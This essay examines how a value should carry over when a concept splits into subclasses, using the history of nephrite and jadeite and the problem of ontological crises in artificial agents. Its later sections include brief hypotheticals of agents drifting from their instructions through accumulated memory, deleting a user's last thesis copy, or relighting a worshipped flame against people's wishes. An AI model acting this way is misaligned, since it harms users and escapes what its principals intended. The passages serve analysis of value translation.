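# Extending a Value to Every Subclass When Its Concept Proves Disjunctive

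## When a valued concept turns out to cover two kinds of thing

Jade, an ornamental stone that carvers in China and Mesoamerica have worked for thousands of years, is actually two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. The American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name* recounts that the French chemist Augustin Damour analysed a Chinese carving in 1863 and found that it differed from nephrite, which geologists already knew from Chinese work. He named the harder stone jadeite. Both stones are still called jade, and buyers still pay high prices for the best pieces of either.

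People attach value to things under a concept. They prize jade, protect a species or fear asbestos, usually without knowing what kinds of thing the concept covers. Sometimes an inquiry shows that it covers two or more unlike kinds, and someone then has to decide what each kind is worth. The old valuation does not settle this, because people made it before they knew of the distinction. The simplest answer, the union rule, gives each kind the value that the whole concept had.

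### Kinds, subclasses and the valued feature

A natural kind is a grouping that follows real similarities in nature. Zinc is an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008). Culinary vegetables are not a natural kind, because people group them by their use in cooking. Members of a natural kind share properties, so people can generalize from one member to others. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of zinc, for example, learns the melting point of the rest. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts this with the class of things that are both round and green. That class includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, and learning about one of them gives no further information about the others.

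The name "jade" covers two distinct minerals, nephrite and jadeite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore gives jade as an example of something many people might mistake for a natural kind of mineral. A mineralogist can safely generalize about nephrite or about jadeite, but not from one to the other. Jade is thus a less unified category than zinc, but a less arbitrary one than round green things.

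A concept of this sort is disjunctive. Each of its members is either of one kind or of another, and no single underlying nature is common to them all. The kinds into which it divides are its subclasses. (A disjunctive concept is a different thing from an empty one. Phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning bodies gave off, turned out not to exist, which left nothing to value. When jade divided, every piece of jade was still on the shelf.)

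This also happens in cognitive science, where Khalidi reports that the most vulnerable categories are the broad ones that critics accuse of lumping several kinds together. Some philosophers doubt that memory is one natural kind but allow that episodic memory (of events one has lived through) and semantic memory (of facts) may each be one. There is a similar argument about emotion. People care much more about memory and emotion than about jade. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how concepts form, describes high-level concepts as repeatedly changing their boundaries, and even their identities, in the ordinary course of inquiry.

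People can dispute whether a concept has really divided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher John Dupré holds that there are countless legitimate ways of sorting the world, that they cut across one another, and that none is uniquely correct. Calla lilies fall outside the botanist's genus *Lilium*, but on Dupré's view a florist who calls them lilies is making no mistake. A jade carver could, with some reason, defend calling both nephrite and jadeite "jade", because for carving they are close to being one material. According to the museum, both are exceptionally tough and rarely break under a hammer blow, so a carver can cut them into fine and intricate forms.

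The carver's reply depends on why people valued jade. Philosophers widely accept that a thing's value depends on its other features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains that one can describe these features, such as being pleasant, without evaluating anything. The valued feature of a concept is the property for which people originally valued its members. For the carver this is toughness, which both minerals have. For a buyer who wanted a stone quarried in China it is Chinese origin, which the jadeite lacks because it came from northern Burma. The carver and the buyer therefore reach different conclusions from the same mineralogy.

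Most valuers could not name the feature they value, though, and it is hard to guess from psychology. People tend to think that members of a kind share a hidden nature that explains their likenesses, so a buyer may have meant to value jade's hidden nature, but jade has two. People are also inconsistent about hidden natures. Khalidi describes experiments by Barbara Malt (1994) in which adults' beliefs about how much H₂O a liquid contained matched poorly with their judgments of whether it was water. They did not count tea as water, although they believed it was almost entirely H₂O, but they did count radiator water, which they thought contained much less. Function, source and location also seem to matter. So a chemical difference between A and B does not by itself show that the valuer cared about chemistry.

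### The union rule and its rivals

Suppose that a valuer gives value *v* to whatever falls under a concept C, and that every C proves to be either an A or a B. Under the union rule, A gets *v* and B gets *v*. In symbols, with V for the valuation:

if V(C) = *v* and C = A ∪ B, then V(A) = *v* and V(B) = *v*.

The sign ∪ stands for the union of two classes, which contains everything that belongs to at least one of them and gives the rule its name. The rule works the same way for three or more subclasses, and *v* may be negative, as it is for pain or a hazard.

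What *v* attaches to needs some care. If it is the value of each single item, the rule changes nothing on the day of the discovery: a jade bowl worth *v* in the morning is worth *v* in the evening, whichever mineral it is. But people also value there being some Cs at all, as when they want a species to survive. Before the split, the survival of any population of C was enough to secure *v*. Afterwards the survival of A is worth *v* and so is the survival of B, and the total at stake (if one simply adds the two) has gone from *v* to 2*v* with no change in the world. Anyone who finds that suspicious has a motive for dividing the value, which is one of the rule's four rivals:

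- Only one subclass inherits: A keeps *v*, and B gets nothing from its years under the shared name.
- The valuer divides the value, so that A and B receive shares that add up to *v*.
- The valuer assesses each subclass afresh and treats the old value of C as no guide.
- The valuer suspends judgment about the subclasses until better evidence comes in.

A fresh assessment may also assign *v* to both. The union rule still differs in where the value comes from, since it assigns *v* to B because C had it.

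### What the valuer had met before the split

A cook has made the same broth for twenty years with a mushroom her supplier calls the pepper-cap, and she loves its flavour. One day a mycologist goes through her basket and finds two species in about equal numbers, as there have been all along. This is a case of mixed experience, in which the valuer had been dealing with both subclasses before anyone noticed the split. Her cousin makes the same broth on the far side of the mountains, where only one of the two species grows. Last week a trader brought him the other under the same name, and the mycologist told him what it was. This is a case of late arrival, in which the valuer meets the second subclass only after forming the value on the first. The word and its division are the same for both cooks, so the cases differ only in the cooks' past experience.

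Her past broths are evidence about both species. Suppose each broth contained one mushroom, which she picked at random from a basket that was half A and half B. The chance that none of her twenty good broths contained a B is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, so she has almost certainly eaten B and liked it. Her cousin has never eaten B. His twenty good broths were equally likely whether or not B has the flavour, so they give him no reason to expect it in B, apart from any resemblance he can see between the two species.

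A basket can be more or less mixed. If B had made up one percent of hers, she would have had about an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) of missing it in all twenty broths, and she would be nearly in her cousin's position.

Another reason to treat the cooks differently has less to do with evidence. She was fond of both species from the beginning, so she would be giving up something she already loved if she now dropped B, while he would give up nothing by declining it.

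Still, past experience with both species can mislead. If she always threw in a handful at a time, A may have supplied all the flavour while B added bulk. And if she bought pepper-caps to ward off some illness, her twenty contented years would be weak evidence for either species, since she might have been just as contented with an inert mushroom. The argument from mixed experience works for features whose absence the valuer would have noticed. The cousin may be right to extend his value to B, but he has to taste it first.

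### Final and instrumental value

A thing has final value when it is valuable "for its own sake" (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, *A Distinction in Value*, 1999), and instrumental value when it is valuable for what it brings about. Exercise is a common example of instrumental value. Most people say it is good because it promotes health, and if it stopped promoting health, they would lose that reason for valuing it.

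This makes an instrumental value easy to recompute. Suppose a healer values a bark because it brings down fever in 60 percent of her patients, and she learns that the bark comes from two trees, which she has been using equally often. She can test each bark separately. If one works in 90 percent of patients and the other in 30, the old figure was an average of the two. The union rule would have kept both barks at 60 percent, which is too low for one and too high for the other. The rule may be a reasonable stopgap before the tests, but it has no use after them.

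When someone holds a final value, meaning they value a thing for its own sake, even a full account of what A and B each bring about won't settle whether the value extends to both. They can still ask whether B has the feature they valued, but to answer they have to know what that feature was. If they answer wrongly, they won't discover the mistake later through disappointing results.

The feature does not have to lie inside the thing, either. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the value a thing has as an end (its final value) from the value it has in virtue of its internal properties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some candidates for final value that depends on outside relations. Monroe Beardsley suggested a rare stamp, and Shelly Kagan the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. An atom-for-atom duplicate of that pen would not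 have signed anything, so close likeness between A and B would not be enough to extend that kind of value from one to the other. With the stamp, a split can even increase the valued feature. If collectors learn that it came from two separate printings, each printing is rarer than the stamp had been, so the discovery increases the rarity they were paying for.

### Agents whose categories change

People can cope with a split without stating a rule, but somebody may have to write one down for an artificial agent. An agent's ontology is the set of categories or states in which it describes the world. Designers often represent the agent's goal as a utility function, which assigns each state a number for how desirable it is. If the agent replaces its ontology, those numbers remain attached to the old states. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gave this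 problem its standard name, an ontological crisis, in which the agent's goal uses categories that its improved picture of the world no longer contains. His example is an agent that starts with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, understood as the movement of atoms. In a quantum ontology, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the goal has nothing definite to apply to.

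Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) has a homelier version. A robot collects spare change around its owner's house until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with modern particle physics. There are no coins in the new model, and the program crashes. Dai thought that people face a crisis of the same type over pain and selfishness, since everyday thinking treats pain as a sort of tag on a person and physics contains no such tag. In practice, he suggested, people keep the old picture and call on physics only where it helps. (One commenter replied that learning that apples consist of atoms had caused no difficulty in eating them.)

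A refinement is a much milder change, in which one old category divides into finer ones and everything else stays the same. For example, a chemist who used to write "a litre of gas" starts to write "a litre of nitrogen" or "a litre of oxygen". Every new category has exactly one parent, so the agent can always look up the old number, and the union rule gives each new category its parent's number. De Blanc's remedy, which he called ad hoc, also works by mapping new states back onto old ones. The goal still refers to something after a refinement, but it doesn't specify whether its author would have wanted the new categories treated alike.

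A good translation between ontologies doesn't settle whether a value extends to every subclass. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to be a function of another's, and it raises the same question about old scientific concepts and the theories that replace them. Such a guarantee would help in a full ontological crisis. But jade translates perfectly well into the new mineralogy as "jadeite or nephrite", and we still can't tell from that translation what jadeite is worth.

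This concerns more than designers, because systems keep changing once they are in use. Persistent memory is now a standard component of production-grade agents built on large language models, according to *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting when such memories go wrong. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one, and how accumulated biases in memory can pull an agent away from its original instructions. Such drift is different from the splitting of a category, but it means that what an agent stores and acts on keeps changing after its makers have stated its goals. An agent that keeps notes on the things it handles could therefore come to sort them more finely than its instructions did.

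Suppose a company instructs such an agent never to delete users' documents, and after some months the agent begins to distinguish the files that people wrote from the copies that their software saved automatically. If it now protects only the files that people wrote, it may delete an automatic copy that was the last surviving version of somebody's thesis. If it protects everything equally, it will fill the disks with copies that nobody ever wanted and refuse to clear them. The union rule never drops a subclass that mattered, but it risks valuing one that never did. Letting only one subclass inherit the value carries the opposite risk. The two mistakes are seldom equally serious, since someone can clear a full disk later but can't recover the thesis.

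## Jade in China and Europe

Chinese buyers took about three centuries to work out what a new kind of jade was worth, and they did so without a written rule. Sun Laichen of California State University, Fullerton, traced the process through gazetteers, travel diaries and palace accounts in a 2011 essay, now online as Lotus Gemology's *From Baoshi to Fei Cui* (2026). Philosophers who mention jade are mostly interested in how its name came to cover two minerals. The value also spread, but at different times and for different reasons than the name did.

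### A green stone from Burma

Chinese carvers have worked nephrite since the Neolithic. The most admired stones came from the rivers near Khotan (Hetian in Chinese), in what is now Xinjiang. The best of those were nearly white, a colour that dealers compare to mutton fat. Translators usually render the Chinese word yù as "jade".

Burmese jade, whose best-known mineral is jadeite, reached China very late by comparison. Some may have arrived after the Mongols invaded Burma in the late thirteenth century, but Sun found no firm written evidence before about 1475, when a eunuch of the Ming court was seeking the stone and even sending it to Vietnam as a gift. His later Lotus Gemology article, *Empress Dowager Cixi and the Chinese History of Burmese Fei Cui Jade* (2026), moves the date to 1474 and identifies the eunuch as Qian Neng.

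For roughly the next 170 years, people could not agree on a name for the stone. Sun counts about ten, including "green yù" and the word for emerald. Most refer to the colour and several contain the word yù, so he concludes that people in Yunnan, the province on the Burmese border, regarded the stone as a yù from the beginning. The name that lasted, fei cui, had long meant the kingfisher and its feathers. Sun traces its first use for the Burmese stone to 1719, when the historian Ni Tui listed it among the baoshi, the class of rubies, sapphires and similar gems. Ni Tui also put it among the blue ones, which leaves some doubt about what he had seen. The doubt is small because Chinese colour words often cover both blue and green, as Liu, Hughes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Bangle*, a book on the naming of jade. By 1887 the classification had reversed, and the gazetteer of Tengyue,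 a trading town in Yunnan, listed every gem under yù, including amber and coral.

The best witness to the change in value is the scholar Ji Yun, who was nearly seventy when he wrote about it in 1793. In Liu and colleagues' translation, he recalled that people in his youth had regarded the Yunnan stone not as jade but as mere stone, like the dull yellow material from Lantian. They added "jade" to its name only as a suffix. By 1793, he wrote, it cost far more than real jade. He attributed this to fashion, observing that over the same fifty or sixty years ginseng, coral and lapis lazuli had become expensive while turquoise and tourmaline had become cheap.

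His remark helps separate whether the stone is jade from whether it is worth what jade was worth. When Ji Yun was young, the Burmese stone had "jade" in its name but was worth much less than jade. By the time he was old it was worth more, yet he still kept the word "real" for nephrite. Turquoise fell in price even though Chinese tradition ranked it among the "four great jades". Being classed as yù neither gave a stone a high price nor kept its price from falling.

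### White taste and green taste

Buyers valued some kinds of Burmese jade more than others. Wu Daxun, an official who wrote about Yunnan's minerals from what he saw there between 1772 and 1782, divided the jade into three classes and thought two of them worth little. Good green pieces of the remaining class were worth as much as baoshi.

Burmese jade, or fei cui, reached the court in 1726 or 1727 by Sun's later dating (his earlier essay has 1733). White nephrite was in fashion there, and the fashion peaked under the Qianlong emperor (reigned 1736 to 1795), who wrote 848 poems about jade, none of them about fei cui. Sun calls the years from 1726 to 1860 a period of "white yù-ization", in which the court judged fei cui by the standard of white nephrite. The pieces that reached the palace were therefore mostly white, pale green or a mixture. People in Yunnan continued to prefer pure green. Ruan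 Yuan, who governed Yunnan and the neighbouring province from 1826 to 1835, wrote that people there did not care for white and valued only green.

The court's approach was reasonable for people facing an unfamiliar stone. They liked whiteness in nephrite, so they accepted the new stone to the extent that it was white. But its best quality was its green color.

Green prevailed at court only under the Empress Dowager Cixi, who held power from 1862 to 1908. In 1877 her household demanded seventeen green ornaments from the customs superintendent at Huai'an, which cost 39,994 taels of silver, about 2,350 each. The official list of her burial goods has at least 39 pieces of "green yù", the palace's usual term for fei cui. Sun has plenty of evidence that she wanted fei cui, although two women who knew her at court thought she liked pearls even better. He describes her reign as the time when the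 palace adopted Yunnan's taste.

Ji Yun found fei cui more expensive than nephrite in 1793, almost seventy years before the court stopped judging it by nephrite's standard. This is puzzling given the argument in Sun's earlier essay that the taste of emperors and their consorts often dictated the gem trade. Either the market changed well before the palace did, or the palace influenced it less than Sun first thought.

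The Chinese had valued nephrite highly for thousands of years before they met jadeite in any quantity. Their pleasure in nephrite was no evidence that they would like jadeite, beyond what they could infer from the resemblance between the two. They had to try jadeite to find out, and people in Yunnan, who tried it first, were also the first to like it.

### Europe's jade and the kidneys

Europeans encountered jade in the sixteenth century, when the Spanish in Mexico and Central America found people wearing and trading green stones that Nahuatl speakers called chalchihuitl. Nicolás Monardes, a physician in Seville who never crossed the Atlantic, wrote that the stones helped against kidney disease and called them piedra de la yjada, "stone of the loins". Liu and colleagues looked for direct evidence that the Aztecs had told the Spanish about such a use and found none.

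The Spanish phrase became the French and English "jade". The Swedish mineralogist Axel von Cronstedt shortened its Latin translation, lapis nephriticus, to "Nephrit" in 1758, and this became "nephrite". Both modern words therefore go back to one American stone, jadeite. The philosopher Ian Hacking told this history in *The contingencies of ambiguity* (2007), which Hughes quotes at some length in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*. Hacking thought that mineralogists probably had samples of true nephrite before 1758.

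Damour separated the two kinds of jade. In 1846 he published an analysis of a milky white piece that a carver in India had cut, probably from Chinese stone, and found it close to the mineral tremolite. The green jade that led him to name jadeite in 1863 had reached Paris after French and British troops sacked the Summer Palace outside Beijing in 1860.

Nephrite is a rock of matted tremolite and actinolite fibres. Its formula is roughly Ca₂(Mg,Fe)₅Si₈O₂₂(OH)₂, a silicate of calcium, magnesium and some iron, and it belongs to the amphibole group. Jadeite is NaAlSi₂O₆, a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and belongs to the pyroxene group. In these ideal formulas the two share only silicon and oxygen. Even without a laboratory, a buyer could have noticed that jadeite weighs about 13 percent more than nephrite of the same size.

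Europe's "jade" was thus a case of mixed experience. Before Damour told them apart, collectors and physicians had handled American jadeite and Asian nephrite under one name, in proportions nobody can now determine. They had not valued the two equally, however. Damour mentioned in his 1863 paper that buyers wanted the green stone more than the white and paid a good deal for even the smallest pieces. Buyers had therefore begun to distinguish the two by colour before his chemical analysis.

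All this experience was worthless for the medical purpose that gave jade its European name. The French writer Vincent Voiture received a jade from a friend, Mademoiselle Paulet, who hoped it would cure him. He wrote in 1633 that he would have to look for more solid remedies. Other owners no doubt felt better after a while, as people with pains in the side often do, and credited the stone. A European who followed the union rule in 1863 would have kept recommending both minerals for the kidneys, though neither helps them.

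### The dispute over the word

In a brief remark in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that the term "jade" applies to two minerals, although the Chinese do not recognize a difference. He was wrong about the history. Ji Yun had compared the prices of the two stones seventy years before Damour named jadeite, and in 1865 Damour himself reported, citing a Chinese merchant in Paris, that the Chinese called jadeite fy-tse, another spelling of fei cui.

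Jade is a harder case for Putnam's theory than his aside suggests. He held that "water" refers to whatever is the same liquid as the water around here. To show this, he imagined Twin Earth, a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. On his account, a visitor from Earth should conclude that the liquid is not water. By the same reasoning, people who had learned their word for jade from nephrite should not have applied it to jadeite.

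Joseph LaPorte replied that the Chinese did the opposite. In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) he attacks the view that scientists discover what belonged to a kind all along, as when they found that whales are mammals and not fish. Jade is one of his main examples. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, he compares the Chinese to the visitor to Twin Earth, since they met a similar substance with a different microstructure. After a period of debate and uncertainty they extended the word to it. LaPorte thinks that the earlier meaning had been open on this point, so that they could have decided either way without making a mistake. (A shared composition does not settle the matter either, he argues, with the help of topaz and ruby.)

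It seems right that no discovery forced the Chinese to choose as they did. But the comparison with Twin Earth is too neat. Water on Earth had always been one liquid, whereas yù already covered turquoise, agate and several other stones besides nephrite, so adding one more was a small change for its speakers. Sun's dates also suggest that views of the stone were scattered across times and places, rather than part of a single debate. People in Yunnan were calling it yù in the 1470s, Ni Tui classed it with rubies in 1719, and the people Ji Yun remembered from his youth hardly counted it as jade.

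If LaPorte is right that "jade" was an open term, speakers who extended it were deciding how to use a word. A buyer who hears of their decision learns nothing new about the stone, so the decision can't settle the stone's value or give the buyer a reason to pay more for it.

Putnam's theory also allows for this. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, stresses that for Putnam two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. A chemist will usually care about composition. A carver may care more about how the stone carves, and could then reasonably call jadeite and nephrite the same stuff. On this reading, we have to know what people want from jade before we can say whether a new stone is jade, so the name gives no independent guidance about the value.

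The early samples prized in China were nephrite, and jadeite came later. In Europe, "jade" first referred to jadeite from the Americas and was only afterwards applied to nephrite. A rule that reserved the old value for whichever kind people met first would therefore favour nephrite in China and jadeite in Europe. That result is acceptable if the rule concerns evidence, since people in the two places had experience of different stones, but it is hard to accept if the rule concerns the minerals' own value.

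Jade arguably never stopped being a natural kind, but is one that belongs to common sense rather than chemistry. People would hesitate to call a new material jade merely because it was green, tough and easy to polish, which suggests that they don't use the word as shorthand for a list of visible properties. The category also still supports inferences. Someone who hears that a bangle is jade can expect it to survive a knock, whichever mineral it is. Jaegwon Kim drew a less favorable conclusion from jade in an argument about pain. The common-sense view supports the union rule only where inferences like the one about the bangle hold. It justifies extending a value based on toughness, but not one based on what people's ancestors wore.

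Ordinary speakers have mostly ignored the dispute. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the experts decided that jade was two natural kinds, and nobody encouraged the public to change how it used the word.

### What jadeite shared and what it acquired

Hughes lists the traditional "virtues" by which the Chinese defined jade: a compact, fine texture, great toughness, hardness, a smooth and glossy lustre, translucency and the ability to take a high polish. Jadeite has all of them. It is slightly harder than nephrite, and its lustre at its best is almost glassy, while nephrite's is waxy. Nephrite is tougher because its fibres are matted like felt, but jadeite is tough enough for the same fine carving. If people had valued only these virtues, the union rule would have been right in 1475, and the buyers of Ji Yun's youth would just have been slow to see it.

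Both stones are beautiful, but for different colors. The Chinese had learned to admire nephrite for a soft near-white, while jadeite's main attraction was an emerald green that nephrite does not have. Buyers eventually came to want that green for itself. In 2012, Hughes thought that most Chinese enthusiasts judged all jade by it, including nephrite. Liu and colleagues report that white nephrite still fetches the highest price, so the older standard has at least survived for nephrite.

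The union rule does not allow for a development like this, because it takes the value *v* as fixed and assigns it to each subclass. In China, the arrival of jadeite, the second subclass, changed what people were looking for in jade. A buyer in 1750 who asked whether jadeite had the quality that made jade precious would have been asking about a quality that was about to change.

Jade's ritual and moral associations are the hardest to extend to jadeite. Confucius praised jade as a symbol of righteousness and knowledge and compared its qualities to the best qualities in people. If the comparison depends on how the stone looks and feels, it applies equally well to jadeite and nephrite. But part of nephrite's standing comes from its history, which jadeite can't acquire by resembling it, just as an exact copy of the pen Lincoln used to sign the Proclamation wouldn't have the original's history.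 According to Hughes, some traditionalists still hold jadeite's short history against it.

Jadeite acquired its own associations through use. The earliest recorded imperial gift of fei cui dates from 1795, when two commanders who had put down the Miao uprising each received a thumb ring of it, along with ornaments of white yù and turquoise. In 1839 the court gave a string of fei cui prayer beads to the Jebtsundamba Khutuktu, a Buddhist leader. During the Taiping war of the 1850s and 1860s, the court regularly rewarded its generals with white and green pieces together. Henrik Möller, who did fieldwork in Ruili, a jade-trading town on the Burmese border, found that some traders there treat fei cui as having only economic value, while for others, especially carvers, it is full of spiritual meaning. Crediting jadeite with nephrite's ceremonial standing would have been a mistake in 1700, but it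 was at least defensible by 1860 because people had used the stone in ceremonies in the intervening years.

By 2012, after a revival of interest in nephrite, white nephrite from Khotan was selling for nearly as much as jadeite. Jadeite had started far below nephrite and then overtaken it, and nephrite later recovered most of the gap. The prices ended up close because of separate demand for each stone, not because the Chinese had followed the union rule.

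### Boundaries drawn by use

The word yù still has a much wider range than "jade". Liu and colleagues say that it covers jasper, carnelian and lapis lazuli as well as nephrite and fei cui, and that these materials are all beautiful, tough enough for intricate carving and able to take a reasonable polish. They compare it to the English "pearl", which covers both freshwater and saltwater pearls without confusing anybody. Chinese speakers already know that yù includes unlike materials, so a chemist who discovered another division within it would not show that they had misunderstood their own concept.

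The union rule hardly applies here, because yù never had a single value to pass on. Mutton-fat nephrite and the dull yellow stone of Lantian were both yù but had very different prices, so knowing that a stone was yù meant knowing only that it might be worth a closer look.

The boundary between jade and other stones can even run through a single object. At Xiuyan in Liaoning, one of China's oldest jade sources, nephrite forms in contact with serpentine, a different mineral, and carvers sometimes leave both in one piece. Gemologists call only the nephrite part jade, but the buyer pays for the whole carving.

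Damour's division eventually entered Chinese through a Japanese glossary of mineral terms. In 1890 the geologist Bunjiro Koto translated "jadeite" as "hard jade" and "nephrite" as "soft jade", and Zhang Hongzhao brought the terms to China in a geology book of 1921. They are still in use, although the difference in hardness is so slight that Chinese traders had never thought it important.

Gemologists long took fei cui to be jadeite, but it too has turned out to include more than one mineral. Many pieces consist largely of two related minerals, omphacite and kosmochlor. Liu and colleagues found that a bead believed to come from a Qing court necklace was mostly omphacite. One fine green stone tested as jadeite on top and omphacite underneath. Buyers had therefore been handling a mix of these minerals all along, often within the same stone, and some of the best pieces are mainly jadeite while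 others are mainly omphacite.

Some gemologists want to label each piece by its dominant mineral, after testing at least twenty spots. A necklace of a hundred beads would need at least 2,000 tests, and these would cover only the surface. The Chinese standard applies the name fei cui to all three minerals and requires that the material have "arts & crafts value". Liu and colleagues favour this solution. They have an interest in it, since several of them work in the gem trade and a fei cui dealer helped pay for their book, but their argument is good. Buyers pay for colour, translucency and texture, which they can see, and they cannot judge a stone's quality from the proportions of the three minerals, so the union rule works about as well here as it ever could.

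Māori have their own category, pounamu, for stone that Polynesian settlers found in New Zealand about seven or eight centuries ago. The word covers both nephrite and bowenite, a translucent kind of serpentine. Nephrite makes a durable blade, whereas bowenite is softer and better suited to ornaments, so a toolmaker had reason to distinguish them where a maker of pendants might not. Māori could use the two stones differently and still call both pounamu.

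New Zealand law has followed Māori usage. The Ngāi Tahu (Pounamu Vesting) Act of 1997 transferred the Crown's natural pounamu in the territory of Ngāi Tahu, the principal tribe of the South Island, to the tribe's governing body. The Act covers bowenite as well as nephrite, so in effect it applies the union rule to ownership. A collector who takes the tribe's bowenite can't defend himself by proving that it is serpentine.

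## An artificial agent whose world-model gains finer categories

New Zealand's Parliament could include bowenite in the Pounamu Act because geologists already knew about bowenite. The designer of an artificial agent may have to write its goal before anyone knows which categories the agent will eventually use. De Blanc's paper on ontological crises gives a procedure for carrying a goal over from old categories to new ones. When one old category divides into two that behave alike, the procedure gives the same answer as the union rule, though he did not design it for splits in particular.

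### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc considers an agent with a simple model of its surroundings that has a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the state may change, and the agent gets a sensor reading. For each action, a table T gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current one. Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent's goal is a utility function U over these states.

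Suppose the agent replaces this model with a better one. U is not defined on the new states, so de Blanc looks for a map φ from the new states back to the old ones. The agent then gives each new state the utility of the old state it maps to, so the translated goal is U∘φ (φ followed by U). The map can be uncertain. If φ sends a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, the new state's utility is 0.7 times the first one's utility plus 0.3 times the second one's.

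Choosing φ is the hard part. De Blanc wanted the choice to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling the states would make no difference, and he wanted a nearly one-to-one match whenever the models were nearly the same. He therefore added a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones (it need not be a true inverse), and chose the pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible. To simulate the new model with the old one, the agent translates a new state into old terms with φ, predicts the effect of an action with the old table, and translates the prediction back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings. De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability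 distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The best pair of maps has the smallest total divergence.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places in a row. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc searched for the best maps with a program that started from random numbers and gradually improved them, and he reported the best of ten runs. The ends of the new corridor went to the matching ends of the old one, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth place to the old third. The new middle place went to the old second and third with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated goal gives 1 to the new right end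 and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

The middle place doesn't matter for that goal, but it would for others. If the old goal had been to stand in the third place, the new fourth place would be worth 1 and the new middle place about half. An agent that had valued both of the old inner places at 1 would value all three of the new ones at about 1. The value of a new state is always an average of old values, so the method can never rate a new state above the best old one, even if the best old category mixed something excellent with something useless.

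De Blanc also considered avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which do not change when the model does. He rejected this because builders care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. In his own method, the search for φ becomes unmanageable when the models are large.

### When one state becomes two

The corridor is not a pure refinement, because the five new places do not sit neatly inside the four old ones. But de Blanc's criterion is easy to apply to a refinement. Replace an old state C with two new states, A and B, and leave the rest of the model alone. Suppose that A and B give the same sensor readings as C did and lead to the same states with the same probabilities. Suppose also that whenever the world enters one of the two, it enters A with the same probability, *w*. Now let φ send both A and B to C,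 and let φ⁻¹ send C to A with probability *w* and to B with probability 1 − *w*. Each model then simulates the other perfectly and every divergence is zero. A divergence can't be negative, so no other pair of maps does better, and none does as well unless the old model had interchangeable states. The translated utilities are

(U∘φ)(A) = U(C) and (U∘φ)(B) = U(C).

This is the union rule. The proportion *w* does not appear in the result, so B gets the full value of C even if B is very rare.

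An agent would have little reason to distinguish two states that similar. In real splits the kinds differ in some way, if only because a piece of jadeite stays jadeite, but the difference often leaves the values unchanged. For example, a robot might tend a lamp in a shrine. Its old model has two states, "lit" and "dark", and it values "lit". Its new model divides "lit" into "has burned without a break since the founding" and "went out and was relit". The old model can't track this distinction, so the simulation is no longer perfect. But the sensor shows a flame in both new states, and the only other old state is "dark", so the best φ still maps both to "lit" and both get the full value. Even if the worshippers care about the unbroken flame, the robot may put it out to clean the lamp and then relight it, because it values both states equally.

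B loses value only if it behaves like some other old state. Suppose Dai's change-collecting robot starts with coins, worth 1, and buttons, worth 0, and then learns to tell foreign coins from local ones. Foreign coins look like coins, but shops refuse them just as they refuse buttons. If φ maps foreign coins to "coin" with probability 0.7 and to "button" with probability 0.3, each is worth 0.7. An owner who wants spending money would think 0.7 is too high, while one who collects coins for their portraits would see no reason to value foreign coins below 1.

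De Blanc's score depends on the tables T and A but not on U, so an agent that wanted to avoid the right end of the corridor would get the same φ as one that wanted to reach it. The method can show how well an old category predicts the behaviour of a new one, but it doesn't use the reason anyone valued the old category.

### Translation in more recent work

Work from 2025 generalizes the theory of translation but leads to the same result for a split. The main theorem of *Natural Latents* is about concepts that an agent infers from several separate observations. Such a concept is guaranteed to be a function of the other agent's concepts if each observation alone determines it and if, once it is known, the observations carry no further information about one another. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Any one region of the gas is enough to find the temperature, and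 once the temperature is known, the details of one region reveal nothing about the details of another.

Jade meets only the first condition. If a mineralogist takes two chips from a stone, either chip is enough to show that the stone is jade. But knowing that it is jade does not make the chips independent, since a first chip of jadeite makes it very likely that the second is jadeite too. The name of the mineral meets both conditions. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the mineral can work out whether the stone is jade, which gives a map from new categories to old ones, like φ.

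*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a "linear ontology translation", a linear function that converts one ontology's numerical description of something into another's. When a category C in the old ontology splits into A and B in the new one, the number of Cs equals the number of As plus the number of Bs, so the translation is *c* = *a* + *b*. A goal that assigned 9 to each C then becomes 9*a* + 9*b*, which assigns 9 to each A and each B.

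A trained neural network might not contain an explicit map from new categories to old ones, so researchers have to test how it treats new subclasses.

### The average and its parts

Whether 9 is a reasonable value for both A and B depends on what the old 9 measured. In the decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, the desirability of a broad possibility is the average of the desirabilities of the narrower possibilities it contains, weighted by their probabilities. For two possibilities that exclude each other,

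des(A or B) = [P(A)des(A) + P(B)des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].
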